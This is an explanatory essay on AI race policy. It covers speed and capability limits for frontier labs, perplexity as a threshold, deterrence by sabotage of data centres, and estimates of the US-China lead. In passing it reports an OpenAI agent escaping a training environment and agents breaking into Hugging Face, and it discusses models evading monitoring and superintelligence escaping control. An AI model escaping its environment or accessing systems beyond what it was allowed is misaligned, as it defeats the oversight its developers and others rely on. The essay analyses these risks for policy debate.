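In the third row, 40 per cent of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader, by reading its research or distilling its models. When the leader halves its speed, the follower loses half of that help and slows to 0.8 of its original speed. The more a follower depends on copying, the more time the leader gains, and a follower that only copied would never catch up. But a follower has a backlog of older ideas to absorb, so it might not slow down until the gap was small.

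The fourth row shows why a supporter of pacing might also want export controls. If the controls also halved the follower's speed, the gap would not close.

In the last row, AI makes research twice as fast for everyone, which could happen if the leader sold its best research tools to the public. The leader again works at half its possible speed, but the follower now covers the seven steps between them in half the time, so the delay is only three and a half months.

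If each developer speeds up only when its own models are good enough, the follower repeats the leader's path seven months later. Slowing down still gains seven months, but the leader gives up a much larger lead in ability. Suppose research doubles in speed at step 10 and neither side holds back. The leader reaches that step after three months and the follower after ten, by which time the leader is at step 24. Its lead is still seven months, but the gap in ability has doubled to 14 steps. A leader that expected this would find it hard to slow down at step 9.

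Amodei wants a year or two and thinks coordinated pacing can provide it without sacrificing the American lead. A seven-month lead is too short for the United States to do this alone. China would have to slow down too, either under an agreement or for lack of chips. Amodei seeks both in his sequel, supporting talks with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

### OpenAI's proposal for limits on ability

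On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable AI may become instead of how fast it improves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say that companies should keep building smarter AI but limit how far superintelligence surpasses people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

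Under the proposal, companies would agree on a series of limits, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing one. People's ability to keep monitoring the models would determine the first limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not set a number for the first threshold. The proposal also leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind. They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment.

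### Why perplexity

They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to an IQ score for a model. Pachocki (2026) had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text, and that most other methods only make use of that intelligence.

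To measure perplexity, a developer has the model predict each token (a word or part of a word) in text it did not see in training. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, its score for that token is −ln *p*. The average score is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and a lower value means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing each time between two equally likely tokens.

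OpenAI tests its models on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.70 to 0.68, or about 50 per cent.

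Small changes in the score can therefore matter a great deal, but nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Yudkowsky made this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It is a serious problem for anyone setting a threshold below the first dangerous model.

Limiting perplexity does have an advantage over limiting computing power. A perplexity limit applies to the result of pretraining, so it automatically accounts for better pretraining algorithms, whereas MIRI's draft treaty has to restrict research as well as computing.

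### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of a shared measure and published Anthropic's loss figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report in Chinese, sets out his three objections.

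The first is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and completing other tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

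The longer record supports him. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI abilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration began in April 2024 and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. For much of that time, a regulator watching only OpenAI's loss would have thought progress had nearly stopped. The measure has become more informative since then, because loss fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

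Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat. A company could stay within the limit by changing how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Honest companies would also have trouble comparing scores, which depend on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens. A shared test would solve part of this problem, but companies would have to keep it out of their training data.

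The third objection is that if rules limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

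Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, ability grew about half as fast as among the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve their speed of progress, to about that of the leader in the first row of the table. Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably work harder on everything else, and progress would then slow by less.

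Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last comes closest to what Amodei's speed limits are meant to control, but it is hard to measure from outside a company.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest controlling what companies do with their chips. Companies would log every computing job and publish the share of computing that goes to making models more capable. In their example, pacing lowers that share from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. They concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but think stricter audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

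### Who would gain from pacing

David Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, objects that pacing would entrench the leading companies. They would help write the rules, and they could afford auditors and embedded evaluators more easily than a new competitor. The Dean and Larsen example partly supports this concern, because a company that uses less of its computing power for research can sell more of it.

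One reply is that the rules could cover only the most advanced developers, so that a smaller company could narrow their lead while they slowed down. This is convincing while the exemption lasts, but once the smaller company reached the frontier, it would face rules that its older rivals had helped to write. Governments could reduce this danger by setting the limits themselves, but they would still depend heavily on the companies for technical advice.

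*Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, describes the idea as a disguised attempt to contain China. Amodei's essays make this easy to believe, because he wants to keep export controls and prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. The controls would also help maintain the lead that gives American companies room to slow down. His supporters can answer that his first two steps require nothing of China and that everyone benefits if American companies avoid a disaster. The third step is harder to defend, because it involves asking China to accept restraint while the controls remain.

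If both countries agreed to halve their speed, China would remain seven steps behind for as long as the agreement lasted. If they agreed to stop at a set level of ability until they had adequate safeguards, the United States would get there first and wait, and China could catch up. A limit on ability, which is OpenAI's approach, should therefore be easier for China to accept than a limit on speed, and harder for an American government that wants to stay ahead.

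### If the lead is smaller than it looks

A leader needs to know how large its lead is to decide how far it can slow down, but companies do not release all their models. Kaplan's article mentions an internal Anthropic model with an ability score of 186.3. Lifland (2026) writes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that the best public model scores 179.4, and that the difference is about as large as the one between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Comparisons of public models therefore miss part of what Anthropic can do, and Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

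Suppose the United States believes it is seven months ahead and plans eight months at half speed, which would use four months of its lead and leave three. If the real lead is only four months, China draws level just as the slowdown ends. A careful leader would slow down in shorter stages and measure the gap again after each one. If it found China closer than expected, it could return to full speed, but it could not recover the time it had already lost.

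### Using the time

A slowdown does little good if companies use it for the wrong work. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, most of the freed computing power went to other models. Kaplan has a similar concern about reinforcement learning, that a badly chosen limit could move effort into more dangerous research.

Embedded evaluators could report whether a company was using the time for safety, and thresholds of the kind OpenAI proposes would hold it back until it could show results. A slowdown with a fixed length ends whether or not the company has shown any. If the leader has slowed for as long as its lead allows and the safety problem is still unsolved, it must either give up the lead or build the next model anyway. MIRI's researchers, who think the safety work might take decades, expect this to happen. Amodei's estimate of a year or two is more hopeful, but it is a judgement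 about research that nobody has done yet.

Slowing AI development may also slow safety research. Amodei's reason for waiting until now was that researchers need capable models to study and increasingly use AI to do the work. If half of their progress depended on having better models, a leader that halved its speed would slow its safety research by a quarter. Over 14 months, it would do as much safety work as it would normally do in ten and a half months. At full speed, it would reach the same level of AI after only seven months of safety work, so slowing down would gain it three and a half months of that work.

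## The case for threatening or using force against a rival's AI project

A government that cannot persuade a rival to stop or slow down can try to end the rival's project by force. People who defend this option disagree about its purpose. Some want all the major powers to threaten sabotage, so that none tries to dominate the others through AI. Others think the United States should prepare to intervene, perhaps militarily, if China is about to reach AGI first. Yudkowsky and Soares would use force only as a last resort, against a country that defied a worldwide ban.

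### Deterrence by sabotage

MAIM comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang had told Trump six weeks earlier, in his newspaper advertisement, that America must win the AI war. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals would sabotage any country that tried to win that war outright.

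Rivals would have reason to act early, because a superintelligence could overcome their nuclear deterrents or escape its maker's control. Russia, for example, would not feel safe just because Washington promised to use the system peacefully. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that rivals could act, because frontier AI depends on data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily, and most AI companies guard their secrets poorly.

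The paper proposes an escalation ladder, a series of responses from spying through covert sabotage and cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. A state that starts low on the ladder can show it is serious and give its rival a chance to stop. If both sides know the ladder in advance, they are less likely to mistake a limited attack for the start of a war.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage already exists, whether or not anyone adopts it as policy, but that it would be stable only under certain conditions:

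- Each state can see what its rivals are building, and can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary AI service.
- Rivals talk about which projects they would treat as threats and how they would respond.
- Data centres stand far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians.
- No state protects its projects so heavily that only a large attack could stop them.

The last condition requires governments to leave some of their most valuable machines exposed to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles.

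Full recursive self-improvement is the main activity the paper proposes to deter. A rival a few months behind might tolerate ordinary progress, but if progress suddenly accelerated, the same few months could mean a far larger gap in ability.

The paper doesn't make clear how much of this is a forecast and how much is advice. Wildeford and Delaney criticise it for this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and a defender of MAIM who replied beneath their article conceded that it could have been clearer. If sabotage is coming anyway, it would make sense for an American president to try to make it less dangerous. But if sabotage is only a proposal, the United States could refuse to take part, protect its data centres and threaten massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

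### A threat without retaliation

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on punishment by the survivors of a missile attack, MAIM works by denial. A rival would wreck the AI project before its owner could benefit from it.

Hendrycks and Khoja use this difference to answer two objections from Wildeford and Delaney, that a country might not know who had attacked it and that its ability to strike back might not survive. Both are serious problems for a system based on retaliation, but sabotage can stop a project even if nobody learns who was responsible.

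Denial also has a weakness. In a 2025 RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that a country loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well continue and risk an attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 100 to a country, stopping voluntarily is worth 0, and a failed attempt is worth −*K*. If sabotage succeeds with probability *q*, racing is worth 100(1 − *q*) − *Kq*. The threat deters the country only if this value is below 0, which requires *q* to be greater than 100/(100 + *K*).

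| Cost of a failed attempt (*K*) | Chance of being stopped needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

The bottom row resembles nuclear deterrence, in which a small chance of punishment is enough to deter because the punishment is so terrible. Sabotage that does a country little harm beyond the loss of its AI project belongs near the top, where punishment deters only if it is almost certain.

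The threat is more effective if a country that holds back can keep something of value. If *K* is 10 and ordinary AI services are worth 30, the required chance falls from 91 to 64 per cent, assuming that sabotage would destroy those services too. This is a good reason to exclude ordinary AI from MAIM's threats.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to race. Such a country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less alarming methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least learn what it intended. These benefits are real, but they make MAIM more a way to obstruct a race than to prevent one. They also predict that no country would in practice race at all costs against such resistance, but that is the point in dispute.

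### Striking to stop China reaching AGI first

MAIM would restrain the United States as much as China. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers what the United States should do to avoid coming second in the AI race. A government trying to stop China from reaching AGI would have to act earlier than one worried only about superintelligence.

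Stokes divides the race into four phases. His recommendations are for Washington to adopt now, but several of them prepare for a particular phase:

- While both countries are pursuing AGI, the United States should keep its technology from helping China's AI industry, track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models, and open diplomatic channels with China as well as with allies.
- For the phase in which one country is about to succeed, it should rehearse the decision in an exercise, to learn under what conditions and by what means it could keep China from getting there.
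- In case China is the only country with AGI, it should prepare to reverse engineer the technology or steal it.
- Once both have AGI, diplomacy and programmes to cushion the effects on society would still be useful. None of the recommendations calls for force at this stage.

CNAS warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it. A president might then never receive a clear report that China was about to succeed.

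*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND exercises of this kind, participants who believed the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Participants' advice depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. An exercise may therefore reveal more about what officials already believe than about when intervention would be wise.

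### What the report said and what the press said

None of the CNAS report's nine recommendations is to attack China, but Stokes reportedly discussed strikes at an online event on 3 September. According to a *South China Morning Post* story excerpted in *Quick Luddite Notes*, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes on data centres. He added that the agencies would have to weigh the risk of a general war. The newspaper also reported that he included preventive strikes, before China reached AGI, among the options to consider.

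Its headline accurately said that someone had urged the United States to "consider" strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, also kept that word, but others dropped it. The German headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) calls it a crazy proposal that the United States "should" bomb China's AGI data centres. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated summary in a monitor of AI incidents, likewise presented an option for study as a proposal.

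Stokes asked officials to find out whether a strike could ever make sense, and an honest study might conclude that it could not. But the difference between studying a strike and recommending one is less reassuring in Beijing than in Washington, because Chinese planners cannot know what the study would conclude. They would be careless not to prepare for a strike.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called attacking data centres because of how China might use them "the height of recklessness". He warned that such an attack could start a war between two nuclear powers.

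Hu Xijin, a former editor of *Global Times*, went further, writing on 5 September that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region and targets in the United States itself. 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese report, adds that Hu wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. He said he wanted to prevent a war by convincing Americans that an attack would bring them too much harm.

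Other reactions were milder. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, attributed the talk of strikes to American anxiety, according to 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026). A commentary on a Chinese-language site in Canada, 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), acknowledged that a think tank does not make American policy but said that discussing strikes openly would still poison the atmosphere. None of these people speaks for the Chinese government, but Hu's article shows how readily an American threat can provoke threats from China in response.

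The CNAS report itself contains a strong argument against a strike. It concludes that building AGI would not automatically let either country dominate the other, because the country that built it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. If so, an attack on China would risk a general war to prevent an advantage that might never appear. The case for a preventive strike is much stronger for someone who expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence and then to a decisive strategic advantage. But people who expect that usually also think there is a high chance of losing control of the AI, and an American project would face the same danger after China's was destroyed.

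### Force behind a treaty

Yudkowsky called for force before either of these proposals appeared. In a 2023 essay for *Time* magazine, he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a data centre by airstrike if it broke an international ban. Coverage of the CNAS report mentioned him as an earlier advocate of bombing data centres, but he wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from building superintelligence.

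The two reasons for attacking depend differently on *e*, which in the race models stands for the harm a country would suffer from a rival's safe victory. A country that strikes to win does so because *e* is high. It might attack even if it were certain that the rival's AI would be safe, and it would continue its own project afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill everyone whoever builds it, so they would want to stop the rival even if *e* were zero, and they would stop their own country's project too.

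A country attacked by a rival trying to win the race would still face domination by that rival, so it would have strong reasons to retaliate and rebuild in secret. Under a treaty that also bound its enforcers, the country could avoid attack by complying. If the enforcers did stop its project, it would be no more exposed to a foreign superintelligence than they were.

MAIM has features of both. It applies to every country, but each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far, and nobody has promised to give up superintelligence for good.

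Under the treaty, force would come only after warnings, diplomacy and sanctions, so a country would know the rule and have time to comply.

Yudkowsky and Soares would accept a high risk of war if those steps failed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack on a forbidden data centre has a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people. The expected loss is 200 million lives, about the same as from an AI project with a 2.4 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people on Earth. An attack that was sure to end the danger would therefore save lives on average if the project's risk were above 2.4 per cent. If the attack had only a one in four chance of ending the danger, that threshold would rise to almost 10 per cent.

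Yudkowsky and Soares find the argument compelling because they expect a risk far above these thresholds. But the calculation depends on the forecast, so it would also justify an attack by a government that had badly overestimated the danger. No government can test the forecast before it acts.

A treaty is also easier to enforce against a small country than against one of its sponsors. If the United States and China agreed to isolate a third country, they could probably stop its project without a world war. If China broke the treaty, only the United States could stop it, and the two would be close to the war that critics of MAIM fear. The treaty would make an American attack look less like a grab for advantage, but China could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

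### Seeing the danger in time

Each of these policies requires a government to know what its rivals are building. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the United States and China cannot observe each other well enough for MAIM to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but these are poor measures of progress. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because clever methods had made up for a lack of resources. The work is also spread over many companies and sites, and a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can report it. Closer surveillance can also speed up the race, because an agent who monitors a rival's research can steal it.

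Arnold describes two kinds of mistake. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, take this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage a harmless project. Or it might not notice a new model design until it is too late. A government that thinks the second mistake would be fatal will prefer to make the first. A rival that understands this has a reason to attack first.

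False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of making a bid for dominance in a given year, and that intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Only 32 per cent of their alarms would be real, so if a government acted on every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would be on harmless projects.

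Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad information could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but say the problem comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This answers only part of Arnold's objection. Governments would certainly spy on one another and misjudge what they saw even without MAIM, but a policy of sabotaging dangerous projects makes a misjudgement more likely to end in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest inspections and chips that report their location, which would help, but rivals would first have to agree to them.

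Outsiders may also be looking for facts the developer doesn't have. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would normally know less about OpenAI's models than OpenAI does.

### Where to draw the line

Even with perfect information, a government would have to decide what justifies an attack. A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but AI improves in small steps, which Wildeford and Delaney compare to slicing a salami. If no single step seems worth a war, a country could reach superintelligence without provoking one.

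Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the paper does name a trigger: a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation by themselves. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

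A vague threat can work, as the reply argues, but the automation of research, unlike a blackout, is not obvious when it happens. The paper's trigger is *fully* autonomous research, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been moving towards that gradually from research in which AI assists people. A company could stay just short of the trigger by keeping a few people in charge of decisions that the AI had in effect already made. This problem was mostly hypothetical when the reply was written, and the events of 2026 have made it harder to answer.

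Timing is another difficulty. David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, argues that self-improving AI might reach superintelligence within days or weeks of crossing the line, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts put the gap at months or years. If AI did improve too fast for a response, they would use inspections to set an earlier line. An earlier line would give governments more time, but it would also forbid more ordinary research, and a violation would look less like an emergency.

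### What sabotage can achieve

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a determined rival. Companies can rebuild data centres or move their training elsewhere, and a government that expected an attack could protect its most important sites or spread the work among many smaller ones. Destroying buildings also would not erase improvements in algorithms.

Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this and set a more modest goal. They want MAIM to delay a destabilising project for some years, until states can build something more reliable. This is a fair answer to the claim that sabotage is useless because it isn't permanent, since a pause or slowdown can also be worthwhile even if it only delays a project.

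But a saboteur would have to keep succeeding. Suppose each attack delays a project by six months, works nine times out of ten and has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war. To gain three years, a country needs six successes in a row. If the attacks are independent, there is a 53 per cent chance that all six succeed and a 26 per cent chance that at least one starts a war. The odds would probably get worse with each attack, since the victim would learn from the earlier ones.

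Sabotage could be more likely to succeed at first. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the supply chains for AI chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. They also think a rival that spent enough to protect itself would fall behind. Both points are better support for using sabotage to gain time in an emergency than for the claim that countries could live with it permanently.

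### Whether the threat would start the war

The most serious objection is that the threat could start the conflict it is meant to prevent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn that a state might attack too early on poor intelligence, and they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* compares MAIM to a hyperactive version of nuclear deterrence, with a constant danger of pre-emptive attack.

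Hendrycks and Khoja reject the charge that sabotage is coercive. They consider it self-defence against an attempt to dominate every other country, which they see as the coercive act. They expect the public to accept this view as people understand the stakes, much as it came to accept nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that a weaker power such as Russia might start a preventive war if it had no hope of sabotaging a rival's project or stealing its models. In their view, a limited attack would be safer than such a war.

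That argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the United States could race to superintelligence in peace. Katzke and Futerman also expect such a race to tempt rivals into war, though they don't argue for sabotage. But it doesn't follow that a country under attack would treat the attack as limited. Most governments now regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as an act of war. In March 2026 drones struck three of Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) describes the strikes as the first documented deliberate military attacks on commercial data centres, but they happened in a war already under way.

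The threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks also weakens the case for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja cite it as proof that vague threats can deter. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar American policy from 2018 as a reason to doubt that China would dare to sabotage an American project. If the American threat is as effective as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, it protects American data centres too, at least from the most destructive attacks, and China's threat of sabotage is a weak deterrent. If China doubts the American threat and attacks anyway, it might be wrong and face nuclear retaliation. Hu's article raises the same problem for an American attack on China.

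A small, deniable act of sabotage might avoid this dilemma, because the victim may not know whom to punish or may prefer not to escalate. The milder steps on the escalation ladder therefore seem the most plausible, but they are also the least likely to stop a country that believes its survival depends on reaching superintelligence first.

Wildeford and Delaney think governments may also fail to act, either because they don't recognise a bid for dominance or because they recognise it but are unwilling to risk war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it, so they will not need much persuading to include AI. The CNAS report gives this some support because it shows that people close to government have begun to think about intervention, but it is weak evidence that a president would order it.

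Mueller has since co-written an alternative. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring AI-fuelled conflict by making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's attempt to exploit AGI. A country confident of surviving a period in second place has less reason to attack the leader, and its rivals have less to gain from a race. The strategy could work if AGI gives its owner a large but temporary advantage. But no country could count on surviving if the first superintelligence could overcome every defence or escape its maker's control.

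## How large the lead is and what losing it would cost

Published estimates of the American lead over China range from almost nothing to ten months. People on every side of the argument quote the shorter ones. Supporters of racing argue that any delay could lose such a small lead. Their opponents answer that a lead of a few months may not be worth taking much risk to defend.

### Measuring the gap

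The most recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), in which the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, whose owners keep the weights private. He takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and looks for the day a publicly released closed model first reached it. The strongest open models are Chinese, so the result is also a rough measure of the gap between the United States and China.

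On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

The figure was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, and using that date instead gives 52 days. The method is also retrospective, so it can't measure how long Moonshot will need to match the 368 scored by Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, until Moonshot has done so.

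The gap is wider in cybersecurity. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two slightly older Chinese models and puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

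The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). According to The Next Web (2026), this conclusion reflects scores on Arena, a public leaderboard. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model scored 1,464, a difference of 2.7 per cent.

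Arena asks users to choose between two answers without telling them which model wrote which. On its scale, a lead of 39 points means that users prefer the higher-scoring model about 56 per cent of the time. Expressing the lead as a percentage of the score is less informative, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would change nothing about the models but would cut the gap to 1.6 per cent.

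| Source | What it compares | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, open and closed models | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, open and closed models | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, open and closed models | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Stanford HAI | Users' preferences, American and Chinese models | March 2026 | 39 points |

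### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions by accident or on purpose, and a company trying to catch up has more reason to do so on purpose.

Even two indexes from the same organisation can give different results. Kimi K3.1 Pro only equalled Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index that Raschka used. Willison reports that on the organisation's main index, it beat Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at its launch, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. A government that wanted to find a lead, or to find that the lead had vanished, could choose the index that supported that conclusion.

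Comparisons of open and closed models also leave out China's closed models, which could make the Chinese look further behind than they are. Unreleased American models, such as the Anthropic one in Kaplan's figures, could make them look closer than they are. Raschka warns that companies may have privately reached the scores he uses before those scores became public. Among Chinese companies, at least Moonshot seems to publish quickly.

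Computing power matters at least as much, and none of these scores includes it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could still run about seven times as many copies. This ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because it counts chips by location and Chinese companies have rented many abroad. But Chinese companies are still short of computing power. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July, because it could not serve them all.

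Three months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how far China's best public model trails in general ability. It is a poor estimate of the whole American lead, which is probably longer for hacking and for any use that takes a very large number of chips.

### How a few months could become decisive

A short lead is decisive only if the leader can use it to do something the follower cannot later undo. Recursive self-improvement is the usual account of how that could happen. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, reports that in some economic models automated research compresses many years of progress into months. If AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace.

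Whether research keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the easy ideas run out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's AI takes six months to double its research ability for the first time, and that a follower takes the same path three months later. Each doubling makes research twice as fast, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, so the second takes four and a half months, the third about 3.4 months and the tenth about two weeks. When the leader finishes its tenth doubling, the follower has not quite finished its sixth. The follower is still three months behind, but the leader's AI is now about 16 times as capable at research.

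If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third 13 and a half. By the third, a three-month lead has shrunk from half a doubling to less than a quarter of one. Much of the disagreement about decisive strategic advantage is over which case is closer to the truth, and nobody has directly measured how much more work each doubling takes.

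### Is AI research accelerating?

The best evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. A small METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

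The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the researchers treat the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

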